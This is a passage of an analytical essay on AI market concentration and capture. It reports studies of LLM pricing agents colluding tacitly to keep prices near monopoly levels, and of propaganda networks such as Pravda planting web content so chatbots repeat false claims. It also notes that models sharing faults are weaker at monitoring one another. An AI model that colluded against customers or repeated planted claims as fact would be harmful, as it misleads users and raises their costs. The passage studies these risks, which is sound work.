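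In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms hire one person each, in random order. Suppose three people apply and only one is good. Each firm's own staff rank that person first 57% of the time, and an algorithm available to both firms does so 61% of the time. Under one standard model of ranking errors that they discuss, each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, so both use it. One of them then hires the good candidate 87.7% of the time, compared with 88.4% if both had relied on their own staff. When the firms share a ranking, the second to hire takes the next name on a list that may be wrong, instead of using a separate ranking.

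The loss in this example is tiny. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a similar hiring market and finds no grave risk to overall welfare. But both models concern unintentional errors. A captured algorithm would do more damage, and the firms sharing it would have given up the separate assessments that might have exposed it.

Rival language models can make the same mistakes even though they are not the same algorithm. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens. On one leaderboard of 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong answers. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.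 These comparisons probably exaggerate the similarity, because even independent test-takers would tend to pick the more tempting wrong answers.

Sharing a developer explains little of this agreement. On the smaller leaderboard, it raised agreement by about 2 percentage points. Accuracy mattered more. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often than two average models. The best systems, which people have most reason to use, may therefore be the most alike. Two models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

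Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate real CVs and used the ratings to simulate a job market in which each firm interviews its top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of these applicants may have been weak candidates whom independent recruiters would also have rejected, so the 20% figure doesn't measure only the harm from similarity between the models.

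AI systems that make similar mistakes are also worse at checking one another. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark the others, weaker models scored too high because their wrong answers counted as correct whenever the marking model had made the same mistake. Maskara's proposal for strong rival systems that watch one another would work less well if those systems shared the faults they were supposed to find.

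Different models also give similar responses to questions with no right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and scored how similar the responses were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. The average similarity between two models' responses to the same request was 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o even wrote some identical phrases.

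Part of that similarity comes from the request, since any two descriptions of a phone case will have a lot in common. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, compared responses that answered the same request with different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of those pairs had similarity scores above 0.8, the level that Jiang and colleagues had treated as a sign of convergence. Pairs in the original study passed that level two to three times as often, so the request doesn't explain all of the similarity. Neither team collected human responses for comparison.

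Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, and 80.5% of the responses compared it to a river. Time drew some of the least varied responses of the 12 topics they tried, and changing the instructions made responses more diverse. This similarity is harmless, but if models also share less obvious habits, a lobby that finds wording to make one model recommend its product may be able to use the same wording on the others.

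### One website, many chatbots

A lobby can also reach several systems at once through the text they learn from or look up. The Pravda network, a large group of pro-Russian websites, seems to be an attempt to do this. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper about training a multilingual model, a French government agency exposed the network in February 2024. The network published more than 3.6 million articles that year, apparently aimed at AI models more than at human readers. John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, told a conference of Russian officials that spreading Russian narratives could "actually change worldwide AI".

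*A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reported an audit by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. Ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about 33% of their answers. They debunked the claims in 48% and gave no clear verdict in 18%, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*.

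Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, thought this exaggerated the problem. They objected that NewsGuard had not published all its questions, had used obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and had failed to distinguish repeating a claim from flagging it as false. In their own test, they asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions, four times each in both Britain and Switzerland. Only 5% of the 416 answers supported the false claim. Another 8% or so cited a Pravda site, usually while casting doubt on it. Nearly all these citations came from Copilot, in response to questions about details that mainstream media had not covered.

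Alyukov and colleagues call such a gap in reliable coverage a data void. They conclude that data voids explain the results better than successful manipulation does, and that ordinary users would rarely see these answers. This is reassuring about well-known subjects but less so about capture, because a lobby can choose a subject that nobody else has covered, or invent one. A rare side effect of a new drug could easily be such a subject.

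The Global Disinformation Index's brief *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) deliberately tested two models on data voids. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated contested or false claims in 70% of its 128 answers, and Mistral Large did so in 71%. One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian town of Volnoye. It hadn't, so mainstream media had reported nothing, but Russian state media had announced a victory. Mistral was asked eight times and gave a different answer each time, ranging from a flat yes to a statement that there was no evidence. Claude repeated the claim but attributed it to the Russian defence ministry and added that it had found no independent confirmation.

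How often chatbots repeat propaganda in tests depends heavily on the questions. A study by the British think tank Demos used 50 narratives from ten articles by a Russian front organisation that poses as a human rights group (Euronews, 2026). About one in six of the 3,000 answers from five models supported the claims, 31% used them without mentioning their origin, and 52% refuted them (InternetUA, *Дослідження*, 2026). NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), a test run with NewsGuard, concluded that chatbots had done "surprisingly well", though some of the companies involved complained that its questions were unlike normal use. These studies show that one source can mislead several systems, but not how many real users have received a false answer.

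Planting material on the web could be much cheaper than bribing every provider. In the earlier example, hiding a side effect was worth 45 to a drug company, but silencing five providers would have cost 50. Suppose the company could instead mislead all five assistants by filling the web with reassuring articles at a cost of 20. It would gain 25, and the articles would still cost 20 if there were fifty assistants. Having many providers therefore protects patients from a company that has to bribe each one, but not from a company that can mislead them all with the same articles.

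Russia's Social Design Agency, which is under Western sanctions, has already planned a large operation of this sort. InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation of 73 leaked documents from the agency. One plan was to create about 200,000 web pages for Germany to influence search engines and chatbots. The operation also set up at least three sites imitating Wikipedia, which a hosting company later blocked. The documents are evidence of what the agency intended, but a contractor seeking government money has reason to make its plans sound impressive.

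Developers can block some of this material. TildeOpen's developers removed the Pravda network and other sanctioned sites from its training data, and believed they were the first to filter a model's data for Russian state propaganda in this way. Filtering a model's web searches may achieve less. A list of banned sites removes propaganda but does not supply the missing facts. When GDI blocked 191 sites from Claude's searches, they almost disappeared from the results, but there was no clear drop in how often Claude agreed with the false claims.

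### Rivals that don't undercut one another

Separate AI systems can also act together without sharing a fault or a source. In Shleifer and Vishny's permit example, officials who sell the same permit undercut one another until the bribe disappears. If each official realised that cutting the price would only lead the others to cut theirs, they might all keep charging what a single boss would charge, without any agreement. Economists call this tacit collusion.

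Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, tested whether AI pricing agents would collude. Two agents, both running OpenAI's GPT-4, set prices for competing products over 300 rounds. After each round, an agent saw both prices and its own sales and profit, and could leave itself notes. The agents could not communicate, and their instructions were to maximize long-run profit, with no mention of collusion.

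At the competitive price of 1.47, neither seller could gain in a single round by changing only its own price. A monopolist that owned both products would have charged 1.92. Fish and colleagues ran the experiment 21 times with each of two sets of instructions, and both led to prices above the competitive level. Profits were close to a monopolist's when the instructions repeated the importance of profit, and the average price was about 1.69 when they mentioned that lower prices increase sales.

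To find the cause, Fish and colleagues returned simulations to an earlier round, replaced one agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let that agent choose again. It chose substantially higher prices. The agents also tended to answer a rival's price cut with cuts of their own for several rounds, which makes undercutting less profitable.

Better models haven't solved the problem. When Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, the average price was 1.79, and the agents earned about 43% of the extra profit available to a monopolist. But both sellers used the same model in these tests, which might have made it easier for each to predict the other.

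Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, put models from four developers in one market. Four sellers set prices for 200 rounds, and Lee ran each combination of models 20 times. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05. The table shows the average share of the extra profit from monopoly pricing that the sellers captured in the last 50 rounds.

| Models running the four sellers | Average price | Share of extra monopoly profit |
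|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 79% |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 72% |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24% |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −15% |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 92% |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 73% |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 33% |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% |

GPT's sellers often raised their prices so far above the monopoly level that customers stopped buying, which hurt both sides. The negative figure for GPT therefore doesn't mean that its sellers competed.

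Using models from two developers did not reliably lower prices. Gemini started every run at 3.00 and Claude at 2.50, both above the monopoly price. They cut their prices in the early rounds and then largely stopped reacting, so prices tended to stay where they had settled. Markets that included Gemini usually settled at higher prices. The combination of four different models was the exception. Half of its runs ended near the competitive level, though three still ended near monopoly profits.

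Lee used each developer's cheapest model with reasoning turned off or set to a minimum, so the ranking of developers may not apply to their best models. The differences between individual combinations were also uncertain after correction for multiple comparisons. Still, Lee summarises a study of pairs of sellers by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, which also found that mixing models from different companies did not reliably prevent collusion. Telling the agents not to collude did not reduce collusion, but outside enforcement did.

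Some evidence comes from real markets, though it concerns older pricing software. Lee cites a study of German petrol stations which found that, in places with two competing stations, profit margins rose after both had adopted such software but not when only one had. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes another possibility, in which a shopping platform and its sellers separately learn to exploit the same weaknesses in customers' AI agents, so that customers pay more without any agreement between the companies.

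Tacit collusion of this kind weakens the case for exit even when people can switch freely. In Brennan and Buchanan's example, greedy governments cut the tax from £1,000 to £700 because each wants the others' residents. If AI agents set the taxes and learned that every cut led rivals to cut theirs too, residents could move freely and still find much the same tax everywhere. They would face something close to a single controller, even though the governments had different controllers, each pursuing its own revenue.

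### Which differences protect people?

Rival models do differ in important ways. Claude and Mistral repeated about the same proportion of contested claims in GDI's test, but Claude flagged or contradicted 60% of the claims it repeated and Mistral only 20%. In Alyukov and colleagues' test, Gemini supported false claims in 13.5% of its answers, while Copilot and Grok did so in 3.8% of theirs in Switzerland. Anthropic and OpenAI also took different positions on military work in February 2026. Developers can evidently train their models on much the same internet data and still produce systems that treat it differently.

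How well differences between AI systems protect against a lobby depends on what the lobby is trying to do. If it wants to bribe the people who run the systems, separate ownership matters most, because it has to bribe honest companies one at a time even if their models are almost identical. A single owner can slant all its models with one decision, however different they are.

Separate ownership offers little protection against planted websites if the AI systems all search the same web and rely on the same pages. It helps more if some systems use other sources, such as clinical records, or don't treat unconfirmed claims as fact. The biases of rival drug makers can cancel out, as in Collina and colleagues' theory, only if the companies also want different things, and random variation in how models phrase their answers doesn't create that difference.

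Using different AI models does not guarantee lower prices. In Lee's experiment, two Gemini and two Claude sellers together came closer to monopoly profits than four sellers all using Gemini or all using Claude. Customers would benefit more from a competitor that keeps undercutting the others than from another that follows their prices.

A regulator could measure some of this independence by putting the same planted claim to every system and recording which ones fail together. Average failure rates do not show this overlap. In GDI's test, Claude presented a contested claim as true in about 20% of its answers and Mistral in about 34%. If those failures were independent, both systems would mislead a user of both on about 7% of such questions. If Mistral failed on every question that Claude did, both would mislead the user on about 20%, and asking Mistral as well would never correct Claude's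 mistakes.

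## How concentrated is the frontier-model market, and who earns the rent?

Control of an AI system that has most of the customers is worth a great deal, even if rival systems are independent of one another. Economists usually measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares. Four companies with 25% each give an HHI of 2,500, while one company with 85% and three with 5% each give 7,300. The index doesn't measure profits, but Cournot's 1838 model of competition connects them to market shares.

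### From market shares to profit margins

The French economist Antoine Augustin Cournot imagined companies that sell an identical product and each decide how much of it to supply. The price then settles at the level where customers buy everything. Suppose company *i* supplies *q*ᵢ units out of a total of *Q*, at a cost of *c*ᵢ each. One more unit brings in the price *P*, but it also slightly lowers the price of all the units the company already sells. The company therefore stops expanding when

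*P* + *q*ᵢ*P*′(*Q*) = *c*ᵢ,

where *P*′(*Q*), a negative number, is the change in price from one extra unit. Now write *s*ᵢ for the company's market share, and *E* for the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which total sales fall when the price rises by 1%. The condition becomes

(*P* − *c*ᵢ)/*P* = *s*ᵢ/*E*.

The left side is the company's margin, the fraction of the price it keeps after paying to supply the unit. The average margin, weighted by market share, is the sum of the squared shares divided by the elasticity, *E*. That sum is the HHI on a scale from 0 to 1. If *E* is 2, an HHI of 1,150 (0.115 on that scale) implies an average margin of about 6%, and an HHI of 8,100 implies about 40%.

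An AI developer's rent is what remains of its margin on answering questions after it has paid for research and training, which cost the same however many customers it has. If its margins total £12 billion and research and training cost £10 billion, including an ordinary return to investors, the rent is £2 billion.

The formula can also go badly wrong. If two companies sell interchangeable products and compete on price instead of quantity, each undercuts the other until the margin disappears, even though the HHI is 5,000. The HHI can also rise while prices fall. Suppose two companies each spend £40 to supply a unit, and the price is £100 minus the total number of units sold. Each company sells 20 units at £60. If one then cuts its cost to £10, it sells 40 units, its rival sells 10 and the price falls to £50, while the HHI rises from 5,000 to 6,800. The more efficient company's profit rises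 from £400 to £1,600, so controlling it is worth four times as much.

A company that wins customers with a better AI model may also lose its lead when a rival releases the next one, so a wide margin this year need not mean a lasting rent.

### Concentration along the supply chain

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated the HHI for each stage in the production of AI, from chatbots back to minerals. The last column of the table applies Cournot's formula, assuming an elasticity of 2 for convenience.

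| Stage | Largest share | HHI | Implied average margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | 19% | about 1,150 | 6% |
| Cloud computing | 63% for the top three | 1,410 | 7% |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% | 4,174 | 21% |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 40% |
| Leading-edge lithography | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 | 50% |

American antitrust agencies treat a market as highly concentrated when its Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is above 1,800. Models and cloud computing fall below that threshold, while high-bandwidth memory, advanced packaging and lithography machines are far above it. High-bandwidth memory is the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip, and only three companies make it. Advanced packaging joins the memory and the processor into one part, and lithography machines print the circuits.

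Akimitsu concludes that the public debate about competition in AI is mostly about the industry's least concentrated part. The conclusion is sound for chips, because nobody disputes that ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. The concentration figure for models is much less certain.

The data come from the marketplace OpenRouter, where about a dozen suppliers shared most of the usage on 20 July 2026 and only the largest had reached 16%. Akimitsu added up the squares of the named suppliers' percentage shares, which gave a concentration index of 1,149, the equivalent of nearly nine companies of equal size. This leaves out the small suppliers that the data lumped together, but that hardly matters because the index would rise by only 100 even if they had 10% of the usage and all belonged to one company.

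The choice of OpenRouter matters far more. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that OpenRouter can automatically send a request to whichever host is cheapest or fastest, so it suits customers who want to shop around. Its figures exclude people who use the ChatGPT app and companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

Akimitsu also counted frontier models by the country of their developer. By that count, the concentration index rose from about 2,977 in 2023 to about 5,539 in the first seven months of 2026, because nearly all frontier models now come from the United States or China. The number of companies matters more than the number of countries to a drug maker that has to bribe each company, but the reverse is true if a government can give orders to every developer in its territory.

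### What counts as a market share?

Other measures make the market for models look much more concentrated. ChatGPT was the main assistant of 58% of the American users in Zou's June 2026 survey, which alone contributes 3,364 to the HHI. By a different measure of chatbot use, ChatGPT's share fell below 50% for the first time that month (Hale, 2026, *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*). A share just under half would still contribute nearly 2,500.

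Revenue is also concentrated, but in a different company. In August, *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) put OpenAI's run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) at over $40 billion and Anthropic's at a reported $65 billion. If those two companies were the whole market, its HHI would be about 5,300. Sales by Google and others lower the real figure, but it stays above 1,800 as long as the two leaders earn more than about 60% of the industry's model revenue.

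Even the leaders' revenues are uncertain. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, put OpenAI's at $50 billion in October. In late November, Parekh (2026), in *AI*, put it at about $70 billion and Anthropic's at $81 billion. Anthropic's share of the two companies' combined revenue is 62% using the lower OpenAI figure and 54% using the higher one.

Shares of usage and revenue differ so much mainly because open models are much cheaper than closed ones. Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66% of OpenRouter's activity in July 2026. At the 2025 prices of $0.23 per million tokens for open models and $1.86 for closed ones, a 66% share of tokens would give open models only about 19% of revenue.

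In *Market Share Analysis for Closed-Weight and Open-Weight AI Models*, the legal scholar Stefan Thomas (2026) considers revenue, tokens, downloads and web traffic as measures of market share, and argues that none of the available data cover the whole market in comparable units. Revenue leaves out free users and companies that run an open model on their own machines. Token counts treat a page of idle role-play as equal to a page of legal advice. Web traffic misses software that connects to a model directly. A download counts once whether the model then serves a million people or nobody. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, address the problem with downloads by combining them with other evidence, including the number of new models that people build from each one. They find that Chinese open models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025, but they study only open models.

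In an antitrust case, the authority normally defines the market, measures the shares, and then judges whether anyone has market power. Thomas thinks these steps merge into a single analysis of competition when nobody can measure the shares properly. An authority would then look directly at effects, such as what customers do when one provider gets worse. Akimitsu acknowledges part of the difficulty, citing the economist Carl Shapiro's warning that concentration may rise because efficient companies are winning customers. But Akimitsu argues that the boundaries of these markets are clear because nobody can avoid any of the stages. That is convincing for lithography, where there is one machine to buy, but less so for models, because a hospital choosing a medical assistant and a student choosing a free chatbot may have quite different alternatives.

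Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026), in *Competition in Generative AI*, did roughly what Thomas recommends. They used card payments by 174 million American consumers to study how people choose among the paid services of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. In April 2026, about 2.9% of consumers paid for at least one of these services, and 2.4% paid for OpenAI's. OpenAI therefore had roughly four in five of the paying customers, so the market was very concentrated.

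Yet Egan and colleagues found little sign that OpenAI could exploit its customers. Depending on the provider, only 20% to 45% of subscribers stayed for a year, though some of those who left may have stopped paying for AI altogether. Subscribers switched more around the release of major new models. The paper's demand model implies that consumers are very sensitive to price, and that people who like AI have only weak preferences for a particular company's version. Egan and colleagues expect consumers to get most of the benefit unless one provider achieves a quality that its rivals can't match.

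The study leaves out free users and businesses. Consumer subscriptions made up about 60% of OpenAI's revenue at the start of 2026 but only about 20% of Anthropic's, so the study is better evidence about OpenAI than about Anthropic.

### The industry's study

*Generative AI* (2026), a study that the consultancy RBB Economics prepared for the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), argues that the whole sector is competitive. It recommends vigilance rather than broad regulation in advance, as one would expect from a trade group for technology and communications companies. CCIA's interest in that conclusion is a reason to check the evidence, but not to dismiss it.

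Some of that evidence is strong. CCIA (2026) reported that the price of GPT-4-level performance, which was leading in 2023, fell from about $20 per million tokens to roughly $0.40 by the end of 2025. More than 90 models from 28 companies appeared in 2025, and the top place on a well-known coding leaderboard changed hands 13 times in 22 months. On one large gateway for developers, the combined share of the three biggest American model developers fell from about 72% to 29% in a year.

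But the best models can stay expensive while older ones become cheap. Demirer and colleagues found that models equal to the best of 2023 became about a thousand times cheaper, while the average price customers paid per token stayed about the same. Customers kept moving to better models as the old ones lost value. A developer could therefore earn a good margin on each new model even though it soon became cheap.

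The figures on how many models companies use are also weaker evidence of competition than they appear. CCIA reports that 78% of companies use at least two families of models, but Demirer and colleagues found that most of the firms using several models gave more than 90% of their work to one. Their data end in 2025, and habits may have changed since. The thirteen changes at the top of a leaderboard could likewise have involved only three companies.

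Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of America's communications regulator, warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026) that a crash like those that followed the railway booms could let dominant companies absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. He and CCIA could both be right, since CCIA's claim is about competition in October 2026 and his is about what might happen after a crash.

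When two companies merge, the HHI rises by twice the product of their market shares. On OpenRouter, a merger of the two largest suppliers would add at most about 610 points and leave the index just below 1,800. Measured by revenue, a merger of Anthropic and OpenAI would put most of the industry's sales under one controller. A regulator that relied on OpenRouter's figures might therefore see little danger in a merger that restored something close to a single target for anyone seeking control.

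In *Measuring Dynamic Competition in Digital Markets* (2026), Reiko Aoki of Japan's competition authority proposes that regulators use a dashboard to track market power, new entrants, innovation, changes of position, switching and access to scarce inputs. The weight on each indicator would vary with the technology and over time, so two regulators using the same dashboard could still disagree.

### What does a leading developer earn?

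Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reports that its revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of the year, fourteen times as much as a year earlier. It reported a loss of $80 billion, mostly from revaluing notes that convert into shares. Excluding the revaluation and a few other items, including shares given to staff, Anthropic made $1.62 billion, or 10% of revenue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gives revenue of $16.8 billion for the third quarter alone, with an adjusted margin of 11%.

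These margins are calculated after the cost of research, so they aren't comparable with those in Cournot's model. Anthropic's second-quarter figures allow a closer comparison. The company took in $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on computing, which left 52% of revenue. That is far more than the 6% implied by OpenRouter's HHI. With an elasticity of 2, even a monopolist in Cournot's model would keep 50%.

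The comparison is rough. Some costs besides computing probably rise with sales, which would make the true margin smaller, but it would be larger if the computing costs include training. The elasticity of 2 is a guess. Demirer and colleagues' own estimate is just above 1, but it is preliminary and describes demand for a model from one host. Still, a gap this large suggests that Anthropic's customers don't regard a dozen suppliers as interchangeable. Demirer and colleagues found a similar pattern on OpenRouter, where Anthropic's new Sonnet models mostly took usage from older Sonnet models and had little effect on other companies' models.

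Most of that 52% went to Anthropic's other expenses, including work on its next models, rather than to profit. Its customers also respond to quality. Its revenue grew by about 147% between the first and second quarters but by only 45% between the second and third. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to models that people liked less and to an impressive release from OpenAI, though some people also blame the season.

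Anthropic earns modest rent today, possibly none, but investors expect much more. Parekh puts the company's market value at about $1.2 trillion, more than 160 times its annualized third-quarter adjusted operating profit. Buying a large block of shares would give someone a claim on future rent but not control of Claude's objective, because the founders hold a special class of shares that, as Mowshowitz reads the filing, lets them largely run the company indefinitely.

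### What pushes towards a single winner

Training a leading model costs roughly the same whether it will have a thousand customers or a billion, so companies with more customers have a lower training cost per customer. Akimitsu cites the economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra, who argue that such advantages in computing power, data and talent push the market for general-purpose models towards concentration.

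Suppose a competitive model costs £10 billion to train, and companies together earn £40 billion from customers after the cost of serving them. Four equal companies can cover their training costs, but if a fifth joined, each would take in £8 billion and lose £2 billion. If the next generation costs £20 billion to train and the market has not grown, only two companies can cover their costs. Price competition would reduce that number further.

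Data can add to a leader's advantage. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes a loop in which a better AI model attracts more use, and the developer trains on the resulting feedback to improve the model further. In the paper's model, the lead grows only if the leader learns from this data faster than the data goes out of date. As a simplified example, suppose a company is 10 points ahead on some test. If feedback adds 20% to its lead each year and ageing data takes away 30%, the lead shrinks to 9 points after a year and eventually disappears. If the percentages are reversed, the lead grows to 11 points and keeps growing until one company has the whole market, which can happen without any unfair conduct.

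Zhang and Zhang's model also includes an opposing force, which they call the Red Queen effect. Customers care how good an AI model is compared with the alternatives, so each rival's advance makes the leader's existing model less valuable, and the leader has to keep investing just to maintain its position.

So far, the evidence from developers' choices fits the Red Queen account better than the single-winner account. Demirer and colleagues found that Anthropic, Google and xAI each led OpenRouter at some point in 2025. The ten most popular models at the end of their study had only 20% of the market four months earlier, and none of them existed ten months earlier. Business customers may also contribute little to the feedback loop, since Egan and colleagues mention that AI companies generally don't train on those customers' data. But rapid turnover among three or four rich companies doesn't make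 entry cheaper for a newcomer.

### Cheap models that anyone can run

A company that releases an open-weight model gives up most of its control over the price. Demirer and colleagues counted 90 companies that ran AI models for customers in late 2025, up from 27 at the start of the year, and more than 20 of them offered some of the same open models. Companies offering the same model have to compete on price, speed and reliability. Open models cost about 90% less than closed ones of similar measured ability.

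Despite that, open models' share of OpenRouter's tokens stayed below 30% in 2025. Customers moved to open models much faster in 2026. On the gateway run by the software company Vercel, open models rose from about 11% of tokens in April to a record 62% on 22 August, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI*. The firm warns against treating one gateway as the whole market, and gateways probably attract the customers who are most willing to switch.

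The rent that closed models can earn depends on how far behind open models are. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

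Whether a developer recovers the cost of training a closed model can depend on staying ahead of open models for a few more months. Suppose a new closed model costs £500 million to train and is worth £100 million a month more to customers than the best free alternative. If an open model catches up after three months, the developer can collect at most £300 million and loses money. If catching up takes seven months, it can collect up to £700 million. Developers can therefore expect to earn more where the gap between closed and open models is wider, as it seems to be in cybersecurity, and where customers need the best model available. Many customers don't need the best model; Demirer and colleagues found that programmers mostly chose models close to the frontier, while people who wanted translation or role-play chose much weaker ones.

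Open weights also limit what a captured developer can do. A lobby that wins over the developer can't alter the copies people have already downloaded. It can still slant the next release, and every company that runs that model will pass the slant on.

This protection lasts only while someone is willing to train expensive models and give them away. Demirer and colleagues describe a market in which hosts compete for most of the income from an open model, so its developer may need other funding, perhaps from the state. If developers stopped releasing open models, the existing ones would remain available, but within a year or so they might be too weak to restrain prices.

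### Where the rent goes when models are cheap

Competition between developers doesn't necessarily lower the price for customers. Suppose customers would pay £100 for a unit of AI service, which takes an hour on a chip and £20 of other costs. When chips are plentiful and an hour costs £10, competition pushes the price down to £30. If there are too few chips to serve all the customers who would pay £100, developers bid the price of an hour up to £80, and the service costs £100. The developers earn no rent in either case, but in the second the chip owner earns a rent of £70 on every unit.

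A single company supplies about 86% of AI accelerators, the chips that run large models, according to Akimitsu. That company depends on suppliers in markets that are just as concentrated, and each of them can add its own margin, as the sellers of complementary permits did. In *The Commanding Heights*, Manidis and Roberts (2026) expect new models to become commodities within months and lasting wealth to go to whoever owns the scarce things AI needs to be useful. They argue from history, noting that Gutenberg went insolvent and that the men who made the great railway fortunes never built a locomotive. Their essay is opinion, and it is easy to choose historical examples that fit, but Anthropic's accounts are consistent with their view. Anthropic spent 48% of its second-quarter revenue on computing and has signed contracts worth $630 billion for more. It must pay 70% of that amount whether or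 not it uses the capacity.

Scarcity doesn't always produce large profits. Akimitsu shows that a rise in an input's price affects the cost of the final product only in proportion to the input's share of that cost. China produces about 99% of the world's gallium, a metal used in chips, which gives an HHI of 9,804. If gallium made up 0.1% of a chip's cost, a tenfold increase in its price would raise the cost of the chip by only 0.9%. But a manufacturer that can't get any gallium can't make the chip. Owning such an input therefore gives a state more power to stop production than to make large profits. China required licences for gallium exports from 2023 and banned exports to the United States in 2024.

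A company can also gain by refusing to sell, which economists call foreclosure. Suppose a chip supplier owns an AI developer and makes £10 on each chip it sells to other developers. If cutting them off would earn its own developer an extra £30 for every chip they no longer receive, the supplier gains £20 a chip by refusing to sell. Many companies that supply computing power have their own models to favour, including Google and Microsoft. Microsoft is also among the partners in Anthropic's computing contracts. Long contracts give developers some protection against being cut off while the contracts last.

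Foreclosure could reduce a market of many AI systems to one without any merger. Short of that, an upstream supplier has less influence over what AI systems tell people than its profits might suggest. ASML can decide who gets its machines, but it has no direct way to make a medical assistant recommend a drug. It would have to refuse to supply machines unless the assistant recommended the drug, and many people would notice.

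Most of these bottlenecks are also beyond the reach of American antitrust law, since they belong to foreign companies or states. Akimitsu thinks industrial policy could ease some of them. Gallium, for example, is a by-product of common aluminium ores, so China's position comes from its refineries rather than its geology. Other countries could build their own refineries, though that would take time and money.

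### Models that nobody can buy

Market shares count only models that companies sell or give away, so a model that a developer keeps for its own staff has a share of zero, however powerful it is. Parekh describes people inside Anthropic and OpenAI who fear what their unreleased models can do. Measures of the gap between open and closed models also leave out unreleased models. If a company's internal model were six months ahead of its public one, an open model three months behind the public one would be nine months behind the internal one.

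A model that a developer keeps for internal use could matter a great deal for capture. Customers don't use it, so they can't switch away from it, and outsiders can't test it for slanted answers. The developer may use it to write code, choose experiments and help train the public models, so anyone who controlled its objective might influence all of those models. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic's central business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. If it works, the company with the best internal model could pull steadily further ahead while market shares still looked competitive.

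### The prize in four futures

*Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) describes four ways the market could develop, depending on how interchangeable models become and how much capital it takes to build one.

- In "Generic AI", models are interchangeable and cheap to build, like medicines whose patents have expired. The value moves to applications and to whoever reaches the customers.
- In "Brent Crude AI", models are as interchangeable as barrels of oil, but only a few very rich companies can afford to produce them. The value goes mostly to infrastructure.
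- In "Specialized Frontiers", general models are interchangeable, but companies with their own data keep a lead in particular fields.
- In "Big AI", each generation of models needs more computing power and money than the last, and a few giants stay ahead of everyone else.

Gahntz doesn't estimate the prize, but Cournot's formula can give a rough idea of its size. Suppose customers spend £100 billion a year on models in every case and the elasticity of demand is 2. The numbers of companies are invented. In the table, the specialised future has five equal fields with one leader each, who can charge 20% more than the cost of supply before customers settle for a general model.

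| Future | Developers | Average margin | Total a year | For each controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic AI | 20 equal | 2.5% | £2.5 billion | £0.1 billion |
| Brent Crude AI | 4 equal | 12.5% | £12.5 billion | £3.1 billion |
| Specialized Frontiers | 5 leaders | 16.7% | £16.7 billion | £3.3 billion |
| Big AI | 2 equal | 25% | £25 billion | £12.5 billion |

The developers would still have to pay for training out of these sums, so the rent would be smaller, especially in Big AI. A quality lead that nobody can match would make it larger. The table also leaves out the value of influence. Each of the four producers in Brent Crude AI might make little money and still advise a quarter of the population. Slanting that advice would be worth a lot to a political party if people didn't notice.

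The most valuable target for capture can also be a company that doesn't develop models. In the Generic AI future, a lobby would gain little from capturing one of twenty developers and would do better to approach the company whose app picks a model for each question. Gahntz thinks the suppliers of chips and computing power win in all four futures.

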